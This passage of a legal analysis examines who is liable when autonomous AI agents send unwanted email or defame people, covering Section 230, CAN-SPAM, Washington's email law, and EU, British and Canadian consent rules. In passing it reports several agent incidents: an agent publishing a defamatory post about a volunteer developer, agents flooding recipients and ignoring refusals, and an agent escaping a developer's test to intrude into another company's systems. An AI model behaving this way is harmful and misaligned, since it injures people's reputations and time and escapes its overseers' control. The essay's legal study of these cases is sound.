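Next, someone must have published the post. The agent uploaded it, but the operator had set up the agent's accounts, told it to create a blog and asked it to post frequently. Even if the operator didn't know this post existed, they could still have published it, because a person can publish something through carelessness as well as on purpose. Under an old American rule about defamatory writing on walls and noticeboards, someone who knows the writing is on property they control and unreasonably leaves it there can also be liable for its continued publication.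 The operator knew at least that the post had drawn complaints, told the agent to "act more professional", and left the post up.

What Shambaugh would have to prove about the operator's fault depends on whether he is a private person or a public figure. A private person generally has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Shambaugh, a volunteer on a software project, was probably a private person. Against a politician or celebrity, the operator's inattention would be a good defence, because someone who never reads the agent's posts cannot know that one of them is false. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count against a defendant, but merely failing to check usually does not.

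All this changes if the operator ordered or approved the attack. Using software to write the post would not then excuse the operator.

### Section 230 and hosts that write

A claimant who cannot find the operator may sue the agent host instead. In the United States, the host's first defence is likely to be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". This is why GitHub is not liable for defamatory comments by its users.

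The protection covers only content that comes from someone else. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a user writes an email and the host only sends it, the user is the only provider. On a service like iLands, a user may supply little more than a goal, while the host's system finds the recipient, picks the topic and writes the text. The host then seems at least partly responsible for creating that email.

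A host could reply that its software is a neutral tool carrying out the user's wishes, or that another company's model wrote the words. On the neutral-tool argument, a federal appeals court held in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, that a site loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not for providing something like a blank comment box. A host that supplies the agent's instructions, memory and reasons for writing contributes much more than a blank box. The argument about the model is stronger when the host passes on its output unchanged, but even then the host's software determined what to ask the model for and where to send the result.

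Section 230 probably does not give a host immunity for text its own system composed. Even without immunity, a host is liable only if the claimant proves defamation or some other wrong. Some claims may fall outside the immunity because they concern the host's own design, such as a failure to stop forty agents from writing to the same person.

### Operator, agent host or model provider

These rules leave courts and legislatures some choice about who should pay. The operator is the natural candidate because they chose the goal, gave the agent its accounts, decided not to read its messages and stand to gain if it succeeds. But *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even careful operators cannot predict everything an agent will do. Other operators may be abroad, penniless or impossible to find. The prediction problem is easier to answer, because negligence law requires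 reasonable precautions rather than perfect prediction, and the operator decides in advance whether to let an agent write to strangers without limits. The difficulty of recovering money from some operators is harder to answer, and is the main reason for looking beyond them.

Operators could also be strictly liable, which would mean paying for harm however careful they had been. Blycha and colleagues regard this as an open question. They warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all unless operators had some way to manage the risk, such as insurance.

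A host is easier to find than its users, sees all their mail together and can fix a problem for everyone at once. Hosts can fairly object that they don't choose their users' goals, and that reading every message would be expensive and intrusive. But a host can limit how many first messages an agent sends and honour refusals without reading any mail, so the law could hold it liable only for failing to take such steps. A host that charges agents for staying active and encourages them to earn the money to pay for it also has more influence over what they send than a webmail company has over its customers' email. Even if hosts' liability were limited in this way, some users would move to software like OpenClaw, which runs on their own machines without a host. They would then have to obtain a mailbox and would be solely responsible for the agent.

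The model provider usually has the most money, and its training affects how an agent reacts to rejection or a shortage of funds, so it could make all its customers' agents more restrained at once. However, it sells a general-purpose product and, as in Rathbun's case, may see only part of what an agent does. Even so, a provider need not have watched every email to be held responsible for continuing to serve an account after credible evidence of harassment, or for doing nothing after learning that its model readily defames people.

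A pending California lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far a provider's duty extends. The state sued on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including the intrusion into Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, Blycha and colleagues report. The agent in the Hugging Face intrusion had escaped from OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider in that incident. A ruling against OpenAI would not necessarily apply to a provider whose customer runs the agent.

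If an agent has a host, the host should generally be held responsible first for unwanted messages, because the harm comes from the volume of mail, which the host controls. The operator should answer for the agent's goal and for anything they ordered or ignored. The case for pursuing the model provider over ordinary nuisance is weaker, unless the provider knew about the problem and could have stopped it.

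### Registering agents to an owner

*How to Count AIs* starts from the difficulty of finding anyone to sue. In its opening scenario, set in 2030, a man asks an AI assistant to improve his internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the connection.

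Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action by an AI system to a human who can answer for it, which they compare to the checks banks make on their customers. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise those units directly.

They think thin identification is necessary but not enough, and give the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Holding Walmart liable may sometimes be useful, but it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, which may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned. Likewise, a careful operator may have no practical way of preventing what an agent does. The agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the threat of losing them could change its behaviour, whether or not it has feelings.

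The proposed remedy is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Identifiable humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A lead agent would hold a digital key and give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100 or only reading network settings. Each action would carry a certificate that a bank or website could check against a public registry. An ordinary recipient would not see the owner's name, but investigators could get it.

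Arbel and colleagues argue that registration should eventually be compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and that businesses should have to check that agents are registered. Voluntary registration would work between parties who choose each other, since a cautious buyer could insist on it. It would not protect people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as recipients of unsolicited email.

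Under the proposal, owners would normally risk only what they put into the A-corp. An operator could therefore divide its agents among a thousand A-corps with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this. Courts could also make owners pay personally where an A-corp had too little money, and owners would remain liable for their own negligence. If these measures proved inadequate, legislators could remove the limit on liability.

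For unwanted messages, thin identification would provide most of the benefit, because it would give the recipient a named owner to pursue. The argument for penalising agents directly, by taking away their resources, is less convincing here. On iLands, the need for tokens gave agents a reason to ask strangers for money. Such penalties would discourage nuisance only if someone enforced them, and few recipients would go to court over an unwanted message.

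### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even without proof that they were at fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. Blycha and colleagues note that courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. An unpredictable agent could therefore count as defective.

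The directive does little about nuisance or harm to reputation, though, because it compensates people only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but not annoyance or lost time. According to the directive's preamble, financial loss or a breach of privacy does not by itself qualify for compensation. The directive also excludes property and data that people use only for work.

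Shambaugh could not have used the directive to claim for a false blog post unless the post had caused him a medically recognised illness. Even then, his claim would be against a manufacturer, not against the operator for running the agent badly. The directive also excludes free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, an exclusion that may well cover OpenClaw. The directive is much better suited to a case in which an agent wipes someone's family photographs. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in claims over AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Other laws, mostly national ones, govern claims over reputation or nuisance.

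### Losses too small to sue over

Moffatt paid $125 in fees and waited 15 months after the flights for a ruling, which made sense for a claim of $880. If a million people each spend a minute on an unwanted email, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total, or about eight years of full-time work, but none of them loses enough to justify a filing fee.

Courts may not count the time people lose reading unwanted messages as an injury. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had emailed as many as 35,000 Intel staff on six occasions. Intel sued him for interfering with its computers, and the California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged the system nor slowed it down. The court held that the time staff spent reading them was not harm to the computers.

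Recipients can sometimes combine their claims in a class action, but they need a defendant who can pay and complaints similar enough to try together. Agents make that similarity harder to establish, because each email may differ in wording, purpose and operator. A legislature can remove much of the difficulty by setting a fixed amount of damages for each unlawful message, so that recipients don't have to prove what their lost time was worth.

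## United States commercial email law

The CAN-SPAM Act, the main American statute on unwanted email, sets fixed damages that only states and internet companies can claim. Congress passed it in December 2003, when it estimated that unsolicited commercial messages made up over half of all email, up from 7% in 2001. The Act is codified as chapter 103 of Title 15 of the United States Code, *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). It allows a business to email strangers without their consent until they object, provided the business is honest about where the messages come from and gives people a way to refuse.

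No court appears to have applied the Act to an unattended agent. The Act's definitions and duties are settled enough for ordinary marketing, but how they apply to iLands and its users depends on interpreting a text written for companies with mailing lists.

### Commercial and non-commercial email

The CAN-SPAM Act mainly covers email whose "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, warns businesses that it applies to single messages as well as bulk mail, with no exception for email between businesses. A pitch that an agent writes for one journalist and sends to a work address can therefore be a commercial message.

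An FTC regulation treats an email that mixes advertising with other material as commercial if a reasonable reader would conclude from the subject line that it contains an advertisement, or from the body that advertising is its main purpose. Relevant factors include whether the advertising comes first, how much of the message it takes up and how the design draws attention to it.

An iLands agent's offer to fact-check an article for $20, one of several offers that Koebler lists, is plainly commercial. A request for a donation probably isn't, because it promotes no product. Jeff Sebo probably received both commercial and noncommercial emails, since some only asked questions, for example about AI embodiment. An agent could also ask a friendly question first and mention its prices only after getting a reply. A regulator could argue that the question was part of the sales pitch, but would have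 to prove that from an email that offered nothing for sale.

The AI Village's thank-you emails fell outside the Act's definition of commercial email. They promoted nothing, and a link to an organisation's website does not by itself make a message commercial. Even the ban on false sender information covers only commercial email and "transactional or relationship" messages, such as receipts and warranty notices. The Act therefore did not require Sage to give Rob Pike a way to refuse further emails, or to comply when Guido van Rossum replied "Stop". An operator could send a million unwanted thank-you emails and ignore every objection without breaking this particular law.

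The Act also does not cover public posts, because it defines an email as a message sent to a "unique electronic mail address". Some federal courts have extended this definition to private messages on social networks, but MJ Rathbun's blog post was not addressed to anyone's inbox.

### Who initiates, who sends and who only carries

To "initiate" a commercial email is to originate or transmit it, or to "procure" it by intentionally paying or inducing someone else to initiate it on one's behalf. An email can have more than one initiator. The "sender" is an initiator whose own product, service or website the email promotes. LexisNexis' *Complying with the CAN-SPAM Act* notes that initiators must follow all the Act's rules except certain opt-out requirements, which apply only to senders. The FTC tells businesses that if they hire a marketing firm, both they and the firm can face legal action.

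When an iLands agent offers to check an article for $20, it presents the service as its own. But the CAN-SPAM Act applies its duties to persons, so the agent cannot be the sender, and a court would have to identify a person or company as the sender instead.

The operator is the most natural choice as the originator of an agent's emails. An operator who told the agent to sell services by email originated its pitches in much the same way as someone who runs a mail merge. An operator who gave it only a vague goal and never imagined that it would email anyone has a better argument against being the originator. Even so, the text of the law does not, on its face, require anyone to have read or approved a message to have originated it.

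PawLogic is probably an initiator as well, because its system finds the recipient, writes the email and transmits it. It is less clear whether the company is also a sender. PawLogic's software would do the fact-checking, and the payment would buy computing time on PawLogic's platform, so the service is arguably the company's own. PawLogic could reply that it gives its users a way to sell their services, as an online marketplace does. If a court accepted that argument and also decided that the service did not belong to the operator, the email would have an initiator but no sender. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, because an opt-out would then not stop anyone's future mail.

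A host's best defence is "routine conveyance", which does not count as initiating a message. It means transmitting, handling or storing a message through an automatic technical process, and it applies only if "another person has identified the recipients or provided the recipient addresses". Google meets this condition when a Gmail user types in an address. A host whose own system searched the web for someone to write to probably does not meet it, because no other person chose the recipient.

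The host could argue that the agent belongs to its user, who therefore chose the recipient through it. This argument is stronger for a company such as Nylas when it only supplies the mailbox, because the customer's software gives it an address and a finished message to send. The argument is weak when the host runs the search for recipients. A model provider is in a better position than either, since it does not transmit any email.

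### What the message must contain

The first duty concerns the header, the information showing where an email came from and how it was routed. A header must not be materially misleading, for example by hiding the email's origin in a way that would stop a recipient or investigator from finding the person who initiated it. Even an accurate header breaks this rule if the initiator got the email account by false pretences. If an agent opened a webmail account by claiming to be human and then sent sales pitches from it, its operator would probably be liable.

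An invented name such as "Leo Ashford", which appeared on one of the iLands emails, is less clearly unlawful. The name identifies nobody, but the email's domain could easily be traced to PawLogic. Under the Act, a "from" line is acceptable if it accurately identifies any person who initiated the message, and the company probably counts as one. The same name on a throwaway domain with hidden ownership would be much harder to defend.

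The FTC can also pursue a business that lets others promote it in emails with false headers. This applies if the business knew or should have known about the promotion, expected to profit from it, and took no reasonable action to prevent the emails or to detect and report them. An operator who collects an agent's earnings and never looks at its emails could fit this description.

Subject lines must not mislead a reasonable recipient about the email's contents. This rule applies if the initiator knew the subject line was misleading, or if the circumstances show that they must have known. One iLands agent offered 404 Media a "story tip" about agents failing to find buyers. If a subject line offering a story tip led to a sales pitch, the operator could say they had never seen it. A regulator might answer that earlier complaints had put them on notice.

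A commercial email must also be identified as an advertisement or solicitation, explain how to opt out and give the sender's valid postal address. The advertising label is not required if the recipient had already agreed to receive the message. Congress barred the FTC from prescribing the label's wording, so the agency could not use that requirement to make agents' emails carry a standard AI notice.

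Of the Act's requirements, the postal address comes closest to making operators identify themselves. If the operator is the only sender, the address must be the operator's, not PawLogic's. But the FTC accepts a registered post office box, which lets recipients write to the operator without learning who it is.

The opt-out can be a web page or a reply address, as long as it is clearly displayed and works for at least 30 days after the email is sent. The iLands emails therefore did not necessarily break the law by lacking an unsubscribe link before mid-September. Christopher told Jonas Kgomo that "no is a complete answer", which invited a reply but did not say that a "no" would stop further advertising. This was probably too vague to count as the clear notice that the Act requires.

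### One refusal and many agents

Once a recipient opts out using the method provided, the sender has ten business days to stop. The sender cannot charge for opting out or require more than a reply or a visit to a single web page. The opt-out lasts until the recipient agrees to receive mail again.

A refusal covers future commercial email from "that sender", so its reach depends on who counts as the sender. If one operator runs a thousand agents that all sell the operator's services, the operator is the sender of all their pitches, and one refusal should apply to every agent, even if the agents use different names and mailboxes.

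The operator might invoke an exception for companies with separate lines of business. If a company presents itself throughout an email as one division, the Act treats that division as the sender. A conglomerate can therefore keep emailing someone about insurance after they have opted out of its hotel offers. But the exception requires real divisions or lines of business. A thousand agents offering similar odd jobs under different names look like one business, although an operator whose agents sold maps, games and legal research would have a stronger case.

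The result is different if the thousand agents belong to a thousand operators who share a host, because each operator is probably a separate sender. A recipient who opts out of one operator's emails has not opted out of the others', and every operator can lawfully send a first email. The host would have to apply the opt-out to all the operators only if it were also a sender. A host that acts for an operator cannot help send that operator's emails to someone it knows has opted out of them, but this duty does not cover its other customers' emails. PawLogic's link for stopping all iLands mail therefore seems to go further than the Act requires, unless PawLogic is itself a sender.

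The ten-day period also suits companies that email people every week or two better than it suits agents. Sebo's forty emails arrived in about a week. Even if he had opted out after the first one and his refusal had bound every agent on iLands, the other thirty-nine could all have arrived before the deadline. An agent can check a list of refusals before each message, so it has no technical reason to need that long. The Act allows the FTC to change the period by regulation.

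An opt-out also applies only to the address that received the email. A professor with a university address, a personal address and an old address on a department's website may have to opt out of the same sender's emails three times.

Congress considered a single opt-out that would have covered every sender. The CAN-SPAM Act told the FTC to plan a national Do-Not-E-Mail registry and authorised it to set one up. In 2004 the FTC advised against this. It feared that, without a reliable way to tell who had sent an email, spammers would ignore the registry or use it as a list of working addresses. The authorisation is still in the Act. A registry could spare people from opting out separately with each of a thousand operators, but only for commercial email and only if operators checked it.

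### Harvested addresses and automatic accounts

Address harvesting, which means collecting addresses from a website by automated means, is one of the practices that can make an existing violation worse. It does so only if the site displayed a notice promising not to give users' addresses to others for sending email, and if the person responsible knew, or must have known, how the address was obtained. An agent searching the web is an automated means, but many pages where people list their addresses carry no such notice.

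This rule is too narrow to cover the email Claude Opus 4.5 sent to thank Pike, whose address it found on GitHub. The rule would have applied only if GitHub had displayed the required promise and the email had been commercial and already unlawful for another reason. The email was neither commercial nor unlawful under the Act, regardless of how the agent found the address.

A second rule covers software that generates possible addresses by combining names, letters or numbers into "numerous permutations". Spammers did this by trying thousands of common names at one domain. The AI Village agents made up most of the addresses they emailed in November 2025, and their guesses could fall under this rule if the emails were commercial and otherwise unlawful. It is debatable whether one plausible guess per recipient counts as "numerous permutations".

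The Act also forbids using automated means to register for multiple email or online accounts and then sending unlawful commercial email from them. This ban would apply to an operator whose agents signed up for hundreds of webmail accounts to send pitches that lack a postal address. It applies less clearly to a host that creates mailboxes for agents on its own domain, because the host is not registering for anyone else's service. But the Act also makes it unlawful to "enable another person" to send from automatically registered accounts, and a court might read that broadly enough to cover a host.

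### Enforcement and the record so far

Recipients cannot sue under the CAN-SPAM Act. The FTC is the main enforcer, and other federal agencies take its place for banks, airlines and some other industries. States can sue on behalf of their residents. Internet access providers, which can include mailbox providers, can sue if a violation has harmed them.

| Who can act | Maximum for each unlawful email | Overall limit |
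|---|---|---|
| FTC | $53,088 civil penalty | None in the Act |
| State | $250 in damages | $2 million, except for false headers |
| Internet access provider | $100 for a false header, $25 for other violations | $1 million, except for false headers |
| Recipient | No claim | No claim |

The FTC's figure comes from the federal penalty table, eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, and has applied since January 2025. It would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but a government shutdown left no price index for October 2025, so the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the increase through its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

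States and providers can claim their actual losses instead of fixed damages if the losses are higher. A court can triple the fixed damages if the violation was wilful or involved harvested addresses or automatically registered accounts. It can also reduce them if the defendant made reasonable efforts to comply, which gives a host some incentive to check that its agents' mail includes a postal address and a working opt-out.

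The fixed damages a state can recover ordinarily reach their limit at 8,000 emails, a number that a fleet of AI agents can exceed in a day. After that, emails without a postal address do not increase the damages unless the court triples the award.

The Act is also hard to enforce against large numbers of small senders. A state can sue over a single false header or misleading subject line, but it must show a "pattern or practice" to sue over missing opt-outs, ignored refusals or missing postal addresses. If forty operators' agents each send one defective email, the operators may have no pattern between them, but the host they share probably does, which is another reason it matters whether the host is an initiator.

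The FTC and the states can get an order to stop even if the operator never reads the agent's mail, because they don't have to prove knowledge to get one. To get money, they generally have to prove some knowledge, though knowledge implied by the circumstances is enough. If the nuisance is ongoing, the order may be more useful than the penalty.

Penalties have been far below the maximum. Verkada, a security camera company, agreed in August 2024 to pay $2.95 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained under the Act. The FTC said Verkada had sent more than 30 million commercial emails over three years and had failed to include or honour opt-outs. The penalty came to about ten cents per email. A year earlier, a part of the credit reporting company Experian had paid $650,000 over marketing emails that gave customers no way to unsubscribe.

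Both were established companies with offices and money. Private lawsuits have produced larger judgments, but the plaintiffs have often been unable to collect. In 2009 Facebook won $711 million from the spammer Sanford Wallace and said it did not expect to receive most of it. The same year, in *Gordon v. Virtumundo*, a federal appeals court ruled against a man who collected spam and sued over it, because he had not suffered the kind of harm an internet provider does. Under that ruling, an individual can't get around the ban on recipients' lawsuits just by running a small mail service.

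Early studies found the same divide between businesses that wanted to keep a good name and senders who were hard to find. In 2005, FTC staff signed up for mail from 100 leading online retailers, then opted out, and reported that 89% honoured every request. But the criminologist Alex Kigerl analysed about two million spam emails from before and after the Act took effect, and reported in 2009 that it had made no observable difference to the volume of spam. Filters now stop most spam, so neither study is strong evidence about email today. Still, they suggest that the Act would improve the behaviour of a host such as PawLogic more than that of an unidentified operator such as Tenner's.

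Congress expected spammers to be hard to find, so it asked the FTC to plan rewards of at least 20% of the penalty for the first person to identify a violator and supply information that led to its payment. No reward programme followed. The FTC may also lack jurisdiction over a non-profit operator, because the Act gives it the same jurisdiction as its general statute, which mostly covers organisations run for profit. If the AI Village had sent commercial email, a state might therefore have had a better chance than the FTC of taking Sage to court.

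### Washington's email law

The Act overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception". A state cannot require consent before the first email or shorten the ten-day deadline. California passed a law in 2003 that would have banned unsolicited commercial email, but the federal Act overrode the ban before it took effect.

Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act, passed in 1998, forbids sending the state's residents commercial email that has a false or misleading subject line or disguises where it came from. Unlike the federal Act, it gives recipients a fixed sum for each unlawful email.

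In April 2025 the Washington Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (González, 2025) that the subject-line rule applied to any false or misleading information in a subject line. Two customers had complained about emails in which the clothing retailer announced that sales were about to end when they continued. Old Navy had argued that the rule applied only to subject lines that hid the fact that an email was advertising. Recipients did not have to show that they had lost money, because receiving the unlawful email was itself the injury.

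Lawyers filed more than 100 lawsuits under the state law in the following year, compared with eight in the previous two decades, according to Cooley's *Washington’s CEMA Amendments Take Effect June 11* (2026). At $500 per email, a campaign that reached a million residents could in theory have cost a retailer $500 million.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) then cut the amount to $100. It applies to every lawsuit filed on or after 11 June 2026, including lawsuits over older emails. It also requires that the person responsible knew the subject line was misleading, or that the circumstances imply they knew.

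The knowledge requirement matters more for unattended agents than for retailers. Someone at a retailer usually approves a subject line and knows when the sale ends. An agent may write a misleading subject line without anyone knowing. A recipient would then have to argue that the operator or host must have known, perhaps because the same agent had misled people before. Before the amendment, the recipient could have relied on the subject line alone.

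Retailers have also argued that the federal Act overrides the Washington rule. *Time to “Re:” Think Your Marketing Emails*, by the trade association Washington Retail, cites *Gordon v. Virtumundo* for the view that states can punish only conduct that would traditionally count as a legal wrong, and that a merely inaccurate subject line does not qualify. Federal trial judges have so far disagreed. Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026) lists four rulings between December 2025 and February 2026 that let claims proceed. Some judges pointed out that *Gordon* concerned domain names and technical header information, whereas these cases concerned what retailers had told customers. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act*, written after one of those rulings, found no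 court that had held the subject-line rule invalid on this ground.

It is less certain whether recipients can bring these claims in federal court, because federal courts require a concrete injury even when a state law does not. In December 2025, a Washington federal judge ruled that a customer of Catalyst Brands had not shown one. In May 2026, another judge ruled the opposite way in a case against Skechers. That judge had asked why the case should not go back to state court. Skechers wanted to stay in federal court, so it argued that its own emails had harmed customers by wasting their time and filling their inboxes, according to Inside Class Actions' *Washington Anti-Spam Law Decision Addresses Article III Standing in CEMA Cases* (2026).

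The Catalyst case is on appeal. FKKS's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back* reports that judges have increasingly paused similar cases to wait for the result, and that lawyers are turning to laws in California, Florida, Indiana and Maryland. The appeal was still pending in September 2026, when Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reported that another judge had returned cases against Macy's and Audible to state court. These claims could continue without access to federal court. In October, a state judge allowed one against Nike to proceed, according to Law360's *Nike Loses Bid To End Suit Over Misleading Email Promos*.

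The defendants in all these cases are well-known companies that put their names on their emails. A fixed sum per message made it worthwhile for lawyers to sue them, but it does not help a recipient find an anonymous operator. If an agent's emails are honest, with an accurate subject line such as "AI agent offering fact-checking for $20" and its host's real domain, a Washington resident who gets forty of them probably has no claim under the state law.

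States have more room to regulate non-commercial email. The federal Act leaves their general laws on contracts, trespass and other civil wrongs in place, and its ban on state email rules mentions only commercial messages. A state could therefore try to regulate thank-you emails like the AI Village's without conflicting with the Act, but it would still have to respect the constitutional protection for free speech. In 2008 Virginia's highest court struck down the state's law against bulk email with false routing information because it also covered anonymous political and religious messages. A law requiring every agent's operator to identify themselves in non-commercial email could face the same objection.

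## Consent rules in Europe, Britain and Canada, and for phone calls

In the European Union, Britain and Canada, a sender generally needs permission before the first marketing email, whereas CAN-SPAM allows marketing email until the recipient opts out. A professor who has never given permission has in effect refused every agent, whether there are forty or forty thousand, without having to write to any of them.

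Much depends on the exceptions, though. The widest ones concern work addresses, which are also the addresses that agents find most easily.

### The European Union

Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, allows direct marketing by email only to people who have consented beforehand. Each member state writes the rule into its own law. "Electronic mail" includes any text, voice, sound or image message that the network or the recipient's device can store until the recipient collects it, so text messages count. Article 13 also requires consent for marketing by "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention". The drafters had automatic calling machines in mind, but the phrase also seems to fit an AI agent that phones people.

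A business that got a customer's address while making a sale can advertise its own similar products, provided the customer could refuse at the time and can refuse in every later message. An agent writing to strangers cannot use this exception for its first email. It could use the exception after a sale, but only for whoever made the sale. If Jonas Kgomo had bought Christopher's memo, it would again matter whether the seller was the operator or PawLogic.

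Article 13 also bans marketing emails that conceal the identity of the sender "on whose behalf" they are sent, or that lack a valid address where recipients can ask for them to stop. An email signed "Christopher" that reveals only the host's domain arguably conceals the operator's identity, even if it would satisfy CAN-SPAM.

The consent rule protects subscribers who are natural persons. The subscriber is whoever holds the contract for the email service, which for a work address is usually the employer. Each member state decides how far to protect companies. Germany also requires consent for emails to business addresses. France allows businesses to email people at work without consent if the offer relates to their job and they can refuse.

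The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties that apply with or without consent, because a work address containing someone's name is personal data. Under Article 14, a sender who didn't get the address from its owner must tell the owner, no later than the first message, who the sender is, why it is using the address and where the address came from. Under Article 21, anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the sender must then stop. Because the objection concerns the person's data, it should cover every address the sender holds for that person.

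These duties also apply to some messages that advertise nothing. If a German organisation had run the AI Village, it would not have needed marketing consent for thank-you emails, but it would have had to identify itself, explain where it found each address and consider any objection. Sage is American, however, and the GDPR covers organisations outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It probably doesn't cover a foreign operator that only sends thank-you notes, but it probably does cover one that emails people in the EU to offer a service for $20.

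Recipients can sue a sender for breaching Article 13. Member states may also penalise communications providers whose negligence contributes to a breach. These penalties could apply to a company that supplies agents with mailboxes, if national law provides for them and the company counts as a communications provider.

### Britain

Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) date from 2003 and remained in force after Britain left the EU. Their basic rule is that a business needs prior consent to send marketing emails or texts to an individual, according to the law firm RPC's *ICO issues fines over electronic marketing breaches* (2026).

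That protection does not cover corporate subscribers, which include companies, universities and government departments, so a sender can email their staff without consent. Sole traders count as individuals, as do ordinary partnerships in England. It would therefore be lawful to send the forty pitches to a professor at a British university, but not to a freelance journalist with her own domain. An agent often cannot tell from a web page which kind of subscriber it has found, so a careful operator would have it skip any address whose owner might be self-employed.

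Emails to companies must still identify the sender and give a valid address for opting out. Named employees can also object under the UK GDPR.

An agent cannot get around the consent rule by emailing first to ask for permission. In 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Honda's European company £13,000 for 289,790 emails asking people whether they wanted marketing. The company could not show that the recipients had agreed to be contacted.

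The maximum fine under PECR used to be £500,000. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised it to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data Use and Access Act* (2026). The increase took effect on 5 February 2026, as the lawyer Ramsay notes in *UK data reform becomes reality*. The percentage matters for a large agent host, which could have treated £500,000 as a running cost, but not for someone running a single agent on a laptop.

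### Canada

Canada's anti-spam law, usually called CASL (*An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy...*, 2010), forbids anyone to send a commercial electronic message without consent, or to "cause or permit" one to be sent. "Permit" comes closer than any word in CAN-SPAM to describing an operator who lets an agent write to strangers without checking its messages. CASL also defines commercial messages more broadly than CAN-SPAM does. A message qualifies if even one of its purposes is to encourage commercial activity, so an agent could not avoid the law by putting its prices below a friendly question about someone's research.

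Consent can be express or implied. Express consent requires the recipient to actively agree, and it lasts until they withdraw it. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the main enforcer, treats an email asking for consent as a commercial message that itself needs consent.

Canada's anti-spam law implies consent in a few situations, such as a purchase in the previous two years. The most important one for agents is when someone has conspicuously published their address, or had someone else publish it. A sender can then email that person if no statement beside the address refuses unsolicited commercial messages and the email is relevant to the person's work. The CRTC's *From Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) Guidance on Implied Consent* gives the example of a training company writing to addresses on another firm's website. The company can offer the marketing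 officer a course on social media marketing, but cannot offer the chief operating officer a course on being an administrative assistant.

A language model can easily write messages that pass this test. An offer to check a journalist's article is relevant to the journalist's work, and an agent can tailor a thousand such offers with almost no effort. The exception also applies to each sender's message separately, so forty relevant emails to one professor from different operators' agents might all be lawful. The relevance requirement was a reasonable filter when tailoring took effort, but it now filters out far fewer messages.

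The sender has to prove consent, so an operator has good reason to keep logs. Blackstone Learning, a training company, sent 385,668 emails to staff at 25 federal and provincial government bodies in the summer of 2014. It argued that the addresses were publicly available, but the CRTC (2016) rejected this argument because Blackstone could not show where it had found any address, whether the address was published with a statement refusing unsolicited messages, or why its courses were relevant to the recipient. An unattended agent could record all this as it searches for addresses. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's server, and so would have had no such records to produce.

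Canada is also unusually clear about when an agent host must identify itself. The CRTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation* advises that a message must identify everyone who has a material role in its content or in the choice of recipients. An email service must be named if it adapts messages to customers' profiles, but not if it only delivers a client's mail. On that reading, a commercial email from iLands should name both the operator and PawLogic. The law also forbids aiding a violation, and a company that could stop a violation but doesn't can be liable.

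The maximum penalty for each violation is C$1 million for an individual and C$10 million for a business. Recipients were due to gain a right to sue on 1 July 2017, with damages of up to C$200 per violation, but the government suspended that right a month beforehand without setting a new date. Business groups had complained that parts of the law were unclear, and the Canada Gazette's *Order in Council Repealing the Coming into Force of the Private Right* (2017) states that the suspension was meant to provide legal certainty. Some of those consulted objected that Parliament had already chosen the date.

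### One agent and a thousand work addresses

Suppose an agent finds 1,000 strangers' work addresses on public web pages and offers each person a fact-check for $20. The recipients' locations determine what the operator must do before the agent contacts them.

| Recipients in | Consent before the first email | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Needed, including for business addresses | Get consent by some means other than a marketing email |
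| France | Not needed if the offer relates to the person's job | Identify the sender, give the source of the address and offer a refusal |
| Britain | Not needed for staff of companies and public bodies; needed for sole traders | Work out which kind of subscriber each recipient is |
| Canada | Implied if the address is published without a refusal and the offer is relevant | Record the source of each address and the reason the offer fits |
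| United States | Not needed | Include a postal address, an advertising notice and a working opt-out |

Only the German rule would stop the whole campaign. Elsewhere the agent could still write to most of the 1,000 people if its operator prepared properly. Consent rules therefore protect someone with a private address much more than they protect professors and journalists, the people iLands agents mostly wrote to.

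A strict rule also blocks some emails that recipients would not mind. It would have prevented Christopher's email to Kgomo, who did not object to being contacted and welcomed the AI label. It also restricts a student looking for a first freelance job, who might write ten careful emails in a week and bother nobody.

### AI voices on the phone

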